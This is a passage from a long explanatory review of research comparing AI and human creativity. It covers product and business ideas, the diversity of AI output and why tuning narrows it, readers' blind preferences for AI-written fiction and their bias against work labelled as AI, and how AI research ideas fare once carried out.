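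The packaging study's weakness is that a single executive rated the ideas. The rating was blind, and the researchers checked for bias by measuring the executive's emotional and cognitive reactions, which didn't differ between the two sets of ideas. But an unbiased rater can still have unusual taste. *Can Generative AI Compete with the Crowd in the First Phase*, a master's thesis (Koenen, 2025), used the same three criteria to compare 100 ice cream flavors from a crowd with 100 from ChatGPT-4. The two raters, who came from different ice cream shops, agreed poorly with each other. On average, their scores showed no difference in novelty or feasibility but favored the crowd on customer benefit, where the packaging executive had favored AI. The studies tested different products, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a result that depends on one rater can't outweigh results from panels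 of hundreds.

The prompt explains more of the novelty gap. For half of the GPT-4 ideas in Boussioux and colleagues' study, the model wrote one idea after another in the same conversation, and the researchers told it each time to make the next one different. Those ideas averaged 3.47 for novelty, almost level with the crowd's, while ideas from separate conversations averaged 3.30. The instruction didn't reduce the value of these ideas, but they were still 5.9 percentage points less likely than the crowd's to get the highest novelty rating.

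Hu and colleagues told every team, human or AI, that judges would look for ideas that were both novel and useful. Even so, GPT-4.1 teams that had no discussion averaged 0.313 for novelty, almost the same as the human teams' 0.309. AI's large lead in novelty appeared when GPT-4.1 worked through a structured discussion or when a reasoning model did the task. It's therefore misleading to discuss how novel AI's ideas are without specifying the model and how it was used.

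The studies also used different standards of novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues' raters compared each idea with products they had seen, Boussioux and colleagues' raters compared it with existing solutions, and Hu and colleagues' judges compared it with other solutions to the same problem. A plan to stop employees from quitting may stand out among the plans in an experiment and still be familiar to personnel managers. People in the circular-economy contest also came from many industries and countries and had months to enter, so their proposals should be more unusual than those of volunteers who had 12 minutes in a room together.

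Newer models may account for the rest, since GPT-4.1 and o3 date from 2025 and GPT-4 from 2023. Terwiesch and colleagues tested newer models on their product task, but they measured how diverse the ideas were, which doesn't show whether each idea had become more novel. This makes it hard to separate progress in AI from differences in the prompts, the judges and the people AI was compared with. In the meta-analysis of 17 experiments, *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, AI's apparent lead in originality also came from a few very large effects, and Hu and colleagues' result is similarly large. Their experiment was careful and used newer models, but its effect of 1.50 is probably well above what a firm would see if it compared AI with its own designers.

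### How well do ratings predict sales?

An answer of "might or might not purchase" counts as 50% purchase intent, so even GPT-4's average idea, at 46.4%, scored slightly below indifference. That figure is not the share of students who would buy the product. The figures are useful for comparing ideas, because the same kind of people rated them all on the same scale, and the results hold up when the researchers convert the answers to numbers in other ways. They are a much weaker guide to how many units a company would sell.

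The evidence linking purchase intent to later value comes mainly from Kornish and Ulrich's work with Quirky, where people came up with the products. The link may be weaker for AI's ideas. A model trained on millions of product descriptions could be especially good at suggesting products that sound appealing in a paragraph, and a survey would not show whether customers would actually buy them. Terwiesch and colleagues did not build or sell any of the 400 products, so their data can't show whether the link is weaker for AI.

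Scores for individual ideas are also noisy. When Terwiesch and colleagues compared ratings of the student ideas with ratings of the rewritten versions, the correlation was only 0.53. Some of the disagreement may come from the rewriting, but much of it must come from which 20 or so people rated each idea. At that correlation, an idea that scores 20 points above average with one panel should score only about 11 points above average with the next. So a company that picks the top scorer out of 100 will usually overestimate how good that idea is. Averages are much more reliable, because luck largely cancels out over 100 or 200 ideas. GPT-4's six-point lead over the students is therefore better established than the merit of any one top-scoring idea. A firm still has to pick the best idea, and AI systems often get that wrong too.

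Ratings are least reliable for ideas that depend on unproven technology. One GPT-4.1 team working on plastic waste moved from economic incentives to blockchain to biotechnology and finally to living organisms. Its idea scored 0.551 for creativity, far above the average for either human or AI teams. The score is novelty multiplied by usefulness, and neither can exceed 1, so the judges must have rated the idea's usefulness at 0.55 or higher. But they had only a short paragraph to judge from, and finding out whether the organisms could do the job at an affordable price would take laboratory work.

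## Does AI produce as wide a range of ideas as people do?

A set of ideas from one AI model is usually less varied than an equally large set from a group of people. In tests that involved inventing products for college students, the gap was large for GPT-4, a 2023 model, but the best models of 2024 and early 2025 nearly closed it. Some prompts also narrow the gap considerably. Tests from 2026 on other tasks still show a gap, however. People who work with AI also produce work that is slightly more alike than the work of people who don't.

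### How researchers measure diversity

Most studies measure diversity using embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier, with one list for each idea instead of each word. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. To score a set of ideas, a program averages the similarity of every pair (4,950 pairs for 100 ideas). Diversity is 1 minus that average.

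Terwiesch and colleagues give the example of an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The first two are stands that make reading more comfortable, so their arrows lie close together. If their similarity were 0.7 and each had a similarity of 0.1 to the strap, the average similarity across the three pairs would be 0.3 and the set's diversity would be 0.7.

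Texts can score as similar on this measure even when they contain different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs still scored above about 0.7, because the answers shared a topic, a length and a tone. Scores also depend on which program makes the embeddings, so a 0.4 in one study can't be compared with a 0.8 in another. The measure is most useful when people and AI have done the same task and the same program has scored both.

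### The gap between GPT-4 and people

Terwiesch and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the students' and GPT-4's product ideas, whose quality they had already tested. The students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.221. GPT-4's had 0.414 with the same prompt and 0.428 when the prompt included examples of good ideas. To find out how much of the gap came from GPT-4's uniform writing style, the researchers had a language model rewrite all 400 ideas. At least 80% of the gap remained, so most of it comes from the products themselves.

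This test compares one model with a whole class of students, so it doesn't show how varied 200 ideas from a single student would be. It is still the right comparison for a firm choosing between a chatbot and a meeting of its staff.

The researchers then reanalyzed data from three earlier experiments and found the same pattern in each. Two of these, by Boussioux and colleagues and by Hubert and colleagues, are discussed above. The third, by Stevenson and colleagues (2022), compared GPT-3 with 42 Dutch students on the Alternative Uses Task.

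| Task | Similarity of people's ideas | Similarity of AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Circular economy: problems | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 (GPT-4) |
| Circular economy: solutions | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 (GPT-4) |
| Consequences of unlikely events | 0.112 | 0.270 (GPT-4) |
| Unusual uses for objects | 0.172 | 0.190 (GPT-3) |

The ranges cover six ways of prompting GPT-4. Two other measures of diversity gave the same result in every comparison. The gap was smallest for tasks about unusual uses and largest for business problems, which have far more possible answers.

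### Have newer models caught up?

Terwiesch and colleagues gave the product task to eight other models, generated 2,000 ideas with each, and scored the diversity of a random 100. The students scored 0.773 and GPT-4, with the same prompt, scored 0.585. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.756, closing about nine-tenths of the gap between GPT-4 and the students. Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, scored 0.752. But newer models' ideas weren't always more diverse. GPT-4o scored 0.679, and o3-mini, from January 2025, scored lowest at 0.495 because it kept suggesting desk organizers.

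The researchers also combined 25 ideas from each of four companies' models. The mixed set's diversity was 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students'. That was only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model. But it was higher than the four models' average of about 0.736, so mixing is a sensible choice for a firm that doesn't know which model is the most varied.

None of these models is newer than February 2025, and more recent evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, November 2026) compared math exercises and essay feedback written by teachers and other people with material from leading commercial and freely downloadable models. Average similarity in meaning was 51% higher among the models' material than among the people's. Prompts that asked for diversity, and extra training, mostly changed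 the wording, not the kinds of work students had to do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that AI's research ideas covered a narrower range than people's.

### Getting more varied ideas from one model

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways to make GPT-4o's product ideas more varied. The table shows the diversity of 100 ideas from each.

| Method | What GPT-4o did | Diversity |
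|---|---|---|
| Random personas | Wrote for invented characters, such as a nursing student who works nights | 0.757 |
| Needs that people identified | Took a problem from a student's idea and solved it in a different way | 0.739 |
| Random constraints | Followed a design rule, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope | 0.735 |
| Chain of thought | Drafted short ideas, revised them to differ more, then wrote them out | 0.698 |
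| Random sonnets | Received a Shakespeare sonnet along with the task | 0.686 |
| Ordinary prompt | Listed ideas | 0.679 |
| Bolder ideas | Rewrote each idea twice to make it bolder | 0.575 |
| Separate conversations | Gave one idea in each new conversation | 0.452 |

The three best methods all gave GPT-4o varied starting points related to products. The sonnets varied just as much but barely helped, because they were unrelated to the task. Stranger personas, including Martians, didn't reliably help either. They made the ideas less like the students', but the new ideas also clustered together. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o repeatedly produced the same kinds of novelty, especially adding a scent.

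Prompting AI with needs that students had identified produced varied ideas, but some of that variety came from the students. Prompting it with random personas produced slightly more variety without any human ideas, so a firm doesn't have to collect needs from people to get a varied list.

The poor result for separate conversations matters for ordinary users. When GPT-4o writes a long list, its earlier ideas are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. In a new conversation, it starts again from its most likely answer. If thousands of people each asked a chatbot for one business idea, they would probably get much more similar ideas than the scores for long lists suggest.

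A firm can also ask for more ideas. The researchers measured how far each student idea was from the nearest GPT-4o idea as the AI's pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000. The average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling at 1,000. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. Some decline was certain, since each larger pool included the smaller ones. Ten times as many ideas cut the average distance by only an eighth, so asking for more looks like a weaker remedy than random personas, though it costs almost nothing.

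### Why do models repeat themselves?

Developers train a language model in two phases, and each could narrow the range of its output. First, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which favors common continuations. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The developers then train it on examples of good answers and usually on raters' choices between pairs of answers.

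Raters seem to like familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to rate the answer that a base model was more likely to produce as more helpful. The researchers calculated that, among equally good answers, tuning a model on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to some power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The first joke's share rises to 66% with a power of 2 and to 92% with a power of 5.

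*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead attributes the loss of variety to a term in the tuning formula that keeps the tuned model close to the original. The paper proves that when groups of people disagree, this term makes the model give the majority's favorite answer far more often than the majority's share of the population.

Much of the loss happens before preference tuning begins, so preferences can't be the whole explanation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. Average diversity over 15 tasks fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the version that reasons before answering and 0.11 in the one that answers directly. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity while learning from example answers,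 which came from only two other AI models, and another 4% during preference tuning. The direct version learned from examples from more sources, and lost 38% at that stage and 23% during preference tuning.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced the problem further back to the base model. When they gave a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, the start of a metaphor about time, it compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help" in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. They also trained the model on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor for each of five topics. If that metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, 48% to 92% of the model's answers used it after training. An implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect until they repeated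 it several times.

This suggests that a model learns its most common answers in the first phase and gives them even more often after the second. The experiment covered only small models and metaphors, though, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output is more varied than the text it is supposed to match.

Developers have a good reason to accept some loss of variety. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in the tuned versions, but an AI judge preferred the tuned versions' stories more than 97% of the time. Versions trained without example answers or preference tuning kept almost all of the base model's diversity, but their stories were no better.

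Users can recover some of the variety by changing the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers along with the probability of each, instead of one answer at a time. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers at once works about as well.

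### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Using several models widens the range of ideas only if the models tend to give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases. Two models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, though both belonged to the Qwen family.

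Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these figures overstate the problem. Answers containing different ideas score about 0.7 on the same scale, so an average of 0.71 between two models is weak evidence that their answers contain the same idea. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. But some of the effect remained. Pairs of the models' answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs known to contain different ideas. In a newer group of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river.

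*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. Different models' answers were much more similar to one another than different people's answers were, even after the researchers accounted for the structure of the answers. This is better evidence that models share a narrow range of ideas than the raw scores in *Artificial Hivemind*, which lack a human comparison, but it covers only short tests and models available by January 2025.

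Patel and colleagues found that newer models converged most on the Alternative Uses Task, where the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases, in 2023, to below 0.40 for those of mid-2026. For ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The researchers compared whole lists of uses, so part of the larger drop could come from lists becoming more alike in format or length. The convergence is compatible with Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that newer models are more varied, because each model could produce a wider range of ideas even as different models' ideas became more alike. But it means that a mixed set of 2026 models could be less varied than the set Terwiesch and colleagues tested.

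### Do people who use AI produce more similar work?

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment on this question, in which 293 people in the UK wrote eight-sentence adventure stories for young readers. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning who had been offered AI ideas. Stories from the third group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (being suitable for the audience and publishable) than stories by people working alone. The least creative writers, judged by the noun test, gained the most.

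The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, similarity to the rest of the group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. Unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these small changes amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's suggestions, which suggests that writers stuck to the idea they were given. All the assisted writers used the same model with a fixed prompt, and writers who direct the AI themselves might converge less.

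Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. A writer who uses AI gets a better-rated story, but if every writer uses it, readers have less variety to choose from.

Later studies mostly agree that working with AI makes people's output more similar, though the average effect is small. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people working with AI. The average effect was *d* = 0.334, according to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random piece of AI-assisted work would have a higher score than a random unassisted piece about 59% of the time. The effect was stronger when a task limited what counted as a sensible idea than in open-ended tests of divergent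 thinking. Some of the evidence suggests that it continues after people stop using AI.

In the data that Terwiesch and colleagues analyzed, most of the gaps between people and AI working alone were far larger than this. The likely reason is that people reject, change and add to what an AI suggests, which restores much of the variety.

### When does lost diversity matter?

Repetition is easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose an AI draws at random from T equally likely ideas. The chance that *n* draws all miss a particular idea is about e^(−n/T), so the expected number of different ideas is

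different ideas ≈ T × (1 − e^(−n/T))

If a model picked at random from 1,000 equally likely ideas, 1,000 draws would give about 632 different ones. With only 200 possible ideas, 1,000 draws would give about 199. The difference is much smaller after 100 draws, at about 95 different ideas compared with 79, and a user might hardly notice it. Real models produce some ideas more often than others, so they repeat ideas sooner than this.

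Now suppose ten firms in one industry each ask the same AI for 100 ideas. If the AI can produce only 200 distinct ideas, each firm gets 79 of them and may be satisfied, but the industry as a whole gets 199 instead of the 632 it would get from the wider source. The firms are then likely to develop similar products and compete for the same customers.

Losing variety matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. If ten laboratories try ten unrelated treatments, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If all ten try the same treatment, and it would work either for all of them or for none, the chance is 10%.

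Someone who needs only one good answer loses much less. By the best-of-N formula, the best of 632 independent ideas should be about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and the best of 199 should be about 2.7 above. Even a modest advantage in average quality would make up for that difference.

The ideas an AI misses may also be less valuable than the ones it finds. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the farther a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 suggested, the less buyers wanted it. The students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. The students' extra variety was mostly unusual products that few people said they would buy.

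## Do readers and viewers prefer stories and art made by AI?

Ordinary readers often like short AI-written stories and poems at least as much as human ones when they don't know which is which. In the most informative experiment so far, trained writers clearly preferred people's prose to that of ordinary chatbots, but they leaned towards the AI's prose once researchers had trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating. Readers and viewers also tend to rate a work lower when they believe an AI made it.

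A blind test of stories comes closer to measuring the real outcome than a survey about products that don't exist, because people can judge a story by reading it, while a firm has to build and sell a product to learn what the idea was worth. People disagree about how much closer it comes, because readers and viewers may want more from art than brief enjoyment.

### Haiku and film synopses scored by computer

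Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, to write haiku, film synopses of up to 50 words and stories of up to 200 words. They took human haiku from a poetry website and drew human synopses at random from an online film database. The human haiku and synopses scored higher than the models'. The researchers had no human stories for comparison.

Computer programs calculated those scores without using readers' opinions. One program measured how far apart in meaning the words of each text were, on the theory that creative writing brings distant ideas together. Another measured how hard each text was to compress, since repetitive text compresses easily. On the compression measure, people did better than the models at haiku but worse at synopses.

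The haiku result may reflect how far the poems strayed from nature, the traditional subject of haiku. People's haiku strayed further than most of the models' did, and straying raises the score for range whether or not it improves the poem. The researchers also didn't know how skilled the human writers were, and their finding that the most creative people outdo every model comes only from the word test.

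Earlier work cited by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a gap. Human judges found that AI stories passed the items on a creative-writing checklist three to ten times less often than professional writers' stories did.

### What ordinary readers like

Readers without special training have judged AI writing more favorably, even when it came from early models. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) tested non-expert readers on a mix of poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of their work. The readers told the two apart 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were simpler and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for AI incoherence.

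In August 2026, news outlets covered a larger experiment with stories, under headlines such as Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely, and asked how good, engaging and absorbing it was.

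On average, readers found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing than human-written ones. They also gave stories higher ratings when they thought a person had written them, and Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories did especially well when readers mistook them for human work.

About 280 people read each story, so their ratings should be fairly precise. But each side had only three stories, and a different set of human stories could have changed the result. The experiment also tested how well ChatGPT writes on a given theme, not how well it comes up with one.

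The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result from an informal quiz on a blog. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. Readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI's. The sample of stories is again tiny, and an author who wins awards for long novels may not be especially good at writing 350-word stories.

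### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

The most informative study compared AI with people who write seriously, and had both experts and ordinary readers judge the writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US programs that award the MFA, usually the highest degree in creative writing. Each writer imitated authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood in passages of up to 450 words. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. The instructions contained 20 sample passages by the author being imitated, a description of that author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen.

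The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, that is, continued its training on a smaller set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the writers and models would later have to imitate.

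Readers compared unlabeled human and AI versions of the same passage and chose the one they thought was better written. In a separate task, they chose the one that seemed closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's version.

| Readers | Prompted AI: quality | Prompted AI: style | Fine-tuned AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: style |
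|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned AI directly, and those for prompted AI follow from its odds ratios. The odds ratios make the preference for human writing look stronger than the percentages do. The experts' odds ratio for the quality of prompted AI was 0.13, which means they picked the AI text 26.5% of the time and preferred the human text by about 2.8 to 1, not 8 to 1. The ratio is this low because it divides the odds of picking the AI text (0.36) by the odds of picking the human text (2.77).

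A related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred AI writing in 62% after the AI was fine-tuned. Each percentage is based on the majority verdict of three experts on each pair of texts, which exaggerates the preference of individual experts. If three judges independently favor the human text 73.5% of the time, their majority will favor it about 83% of the time.

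Fine-tuning helped most with imitation. Experts preferred the fine-tuned model's version for style about three times in four, but their preference for its quality was modest, with data compatible with a rate anywhere from 52% to 63%. When the researchers pooled both groups of readers, the readers preferred the quality of the AI's version for 28 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had published made little difference.

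General readers slightly preferred the AI's prose to human prose, even without fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, close to the 57% in their own experiment.

The experiment compared AI with talented early-career writers who were imitating authors such as Han Kang, so it doesn't show that AI writes better than Han Kang herself. The researchers left the original authors' passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognized them or looked them up. Both the AI and the human writers worked from a summary of an existing passage, so neither had to invent characters or a plot. The experiment tested only how well they wrote prose in someone else's style, an unusual task for writers whose teachers tell them to find their own voice.

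The experts' dislike of prompted AI may also be out of date, since the models tested are two years old. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool, reports that newer models seem to write better, but that people have still regarded fiction from a plain prompt as inferior. Complaints include clichés, a lack of subtext, and moralizing endings.

### Why experts and ordinary readers disagree

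The earlier comparison of poets and students found almost no relation between their ratings of the same poems, so it isn't surprising that experts and general readers disagree about AI writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every judge to explain each choice. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often said a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

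AI's writing habits suit the first list better than the second. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analyzed more than 50,000 AI-generated stories and found that they "over-explain themes and favor tidy, single-track plots", as 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports. Human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and moved around more in time. Weisberg explains the Villanova result in much the same way. ChatGPT's versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them. Someone reading one story for a survey may appreciate having the theme explained, but an MFA student has probably learned from years of workshops to cut such explanations.

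Experience matters too, because a phrase only becomes a cliché for someone who has read it many times. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage the more confidently Pangram, an AI-detection program, identified it as AI. General readers barely reacted to the same signs of AI writing. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on experts, and the three features of style that the researchers measured accounted for about 25% in total, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Fine-tuning removed much of this recognizable style. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI but 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

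The newest models still have a recognizable style when people simply prompt them. In *Frontier models need only one text* (December 2026), which used stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models, leading models could identify AI text about as well as specialized detectors and could often name the company whose model wrote it. A recognizable style isn't necessarily bad, but experts may tire of it.

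Part of the gap could come from effort rather than taste. The experts earned $75 for judging ten pairs for quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour and had less reason to read closely. General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for the quality of prompted passages, while experts scored 0.41. General readers therefore slightly preferred AI prose overall, but they disagreed too much for this to count as a shared taste.

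### What happens when people know an AI made it

Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the effect of its supposed author by changing only the label. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports such an experiment with 556 people, who compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4's versions. The book, published in 1947, retells one anecdote in 99 ways. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped ones. Readers were 13.7 percentage points more likely to prefer a passage when it was attributed to a person. The effect is fairly small (Cohen's *h*, the counterpart of *d* for percentages, was 0.28), but it is big enough to reverse a close result such as the 54% in the New York Times quiz.

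Thirteen AI models judged the same passages and favored those labeled as human-written by 34.3 points. The models presumably learned this preference from what people write, since resentment of competition from machines can't explain it.

The same paper cites an older experiment in which readers found metaphors more meaningful, and understood them faster, when they believed the author was a "famous 20th-century poet" rather than "a computer program". The poet's fame, and not just being human, could account for some of the difference, so an unknown amateur would have been a fairer comparison.

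Readers and viewers seem to be biased against work they believe AI made. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports on a study in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* which found that people consistently judged creative writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it, and that this bias was very hard to overcome. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-generated paintings, randomly labeling some of them "human-created". Viewers liked the paintings with that label more, and found them more beautiful, more profound and worth more money.

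People's ratings may not match their behavior. In an experiment Johnson (2025) describes in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, participants said they preferred a story by a person, but most were willing to spend just as much time and money on a story with an AI label. If book buyers behave the same way, requiring publishers to disclose AI authorship would protect human writers less than the ratings suggest. Price could matter more than disclosure. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, compared with about $25,000 for one of their MFA writers, though the AI's text would still need a lot of human editing to become a book.

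### Does winning a blind test show artistic worth?

If stories exist to move and entertain people, the fairest judge of whether a story works is a reader who doesn't know who wrote it. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen for a similar reason. Someone who laughed at a comic story found it funny, whether a person or an AI wrote it. On this view, the labelling effect is a prejudice that audiences should learn to ignore.

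The opposing view is that people value a work partly for who made it and why. Memoir is the clearest case. Annie Ernaux, one of the authors whom the MFA writers and the models imitated, writes largely about her own life. A flawless imitation that described the death of a mother who never existed would lack something Ernaux's readers care about, even if none of them could tell the difference. A reader who thought less of it after learning the truth would be responding to a relevant fact about the book. This argument is much harder to make for a thriller, because few readers care whether the author has experienced anything like the events in it.

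Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers from their study after telling them that they had sometimes preferred the AI's text. Many had lost confidence in their own taste, and they began to see the purpose of writing as process and intention rather than the quality of the prose. Good prose had always come from human authors, so writers had never needed to decide whether they cared about the prose or the human authorship, though a skeptic could fairly say that they changed their standard after seeing the result.

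I would not settle the question by counting votes on 450-word passages. Neither view requires it, since even someone who thinks only the audience matters should want to know what the audience thinks after a whole book.

Readers can't judge from a passage whether a plot holds together or whether a character is worth following for 300 pages. In an interview in the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, one of the researchers is fairly confident that the imitation of style would carry over to longer work, but calls coherence across a whole book the bigger challenge.

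Each reader in a blind test also sees very few texts, so the tests don't reveal the sameness described in the previous section. Someone may enjoy one story with a tidy plot and a clearly stated moral but be bored by the twentieth like it. Lasting works also tend to reward a second reading, and none of these experiments asked anyone to read a story twice.

*SAGE* (2026) tried to measure deeper literary qualities in classics, commercial genre fiction and AI stories. The AI stories did better on skills that follow a pattern than on those that require the writer to take a stance, where they fell well short of human literature. But the judges were language models, whose training data includes a great deal of praise for the classics, and this may have biased their scores. Most human fiction doesn't last either, so the absence of an AI classic after four years of chatbots is weak evidence that there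 will never be one. A better test would give people whole books without naming the authors, and ask them a year later which ones they remember.

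## Do AI's research ideas hold up when they are carried out?

Experts have rated AI's research ideas above those of other experts, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. That result comes from a 2024 model. Newer AI agents can do most of a research project's technical work themselves. But in tests from 2026, they coped badly when their first ideas failed, and their studies introduced fewer new ideas than people's did.

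A research proposal, like the product pitches in earlier experiments, only describes what might happen, but someone can test it by running the proposed experiment. Few comparisons of AI with people have tested proposals this way, because it is slow and expensive.

### The same ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the largest comparison of this kind. In an earlier stage, 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, wrote research ideas. An AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics, which included reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models that one person could test within three months. A panel of 79 experts rated the ideas blind and judged the AI's significantly more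 novel.

For the second stage, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea on a topic they knew, without saying where it came from. Of the ideas, 24 came from AI and 19 from people. The researchers could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects blind, and each project received four or five reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

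| Measure | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI's ideas scored higher than people's on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. The overall score for people's ideas fell clearly, while their other three scores barely changed.

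Careless execution of the AI's ideas doesn't seem to explain this. Reviewers found the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.42 for the AI's ideas and 6.48 for people's) and gave their code the same average score. The researchers who worked on the AI's ideas spent fewer hours on them (94, compared with 113 for people's ideas) but said they knew their topics slightly better.

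### Why the fall is significant but the final difference is not

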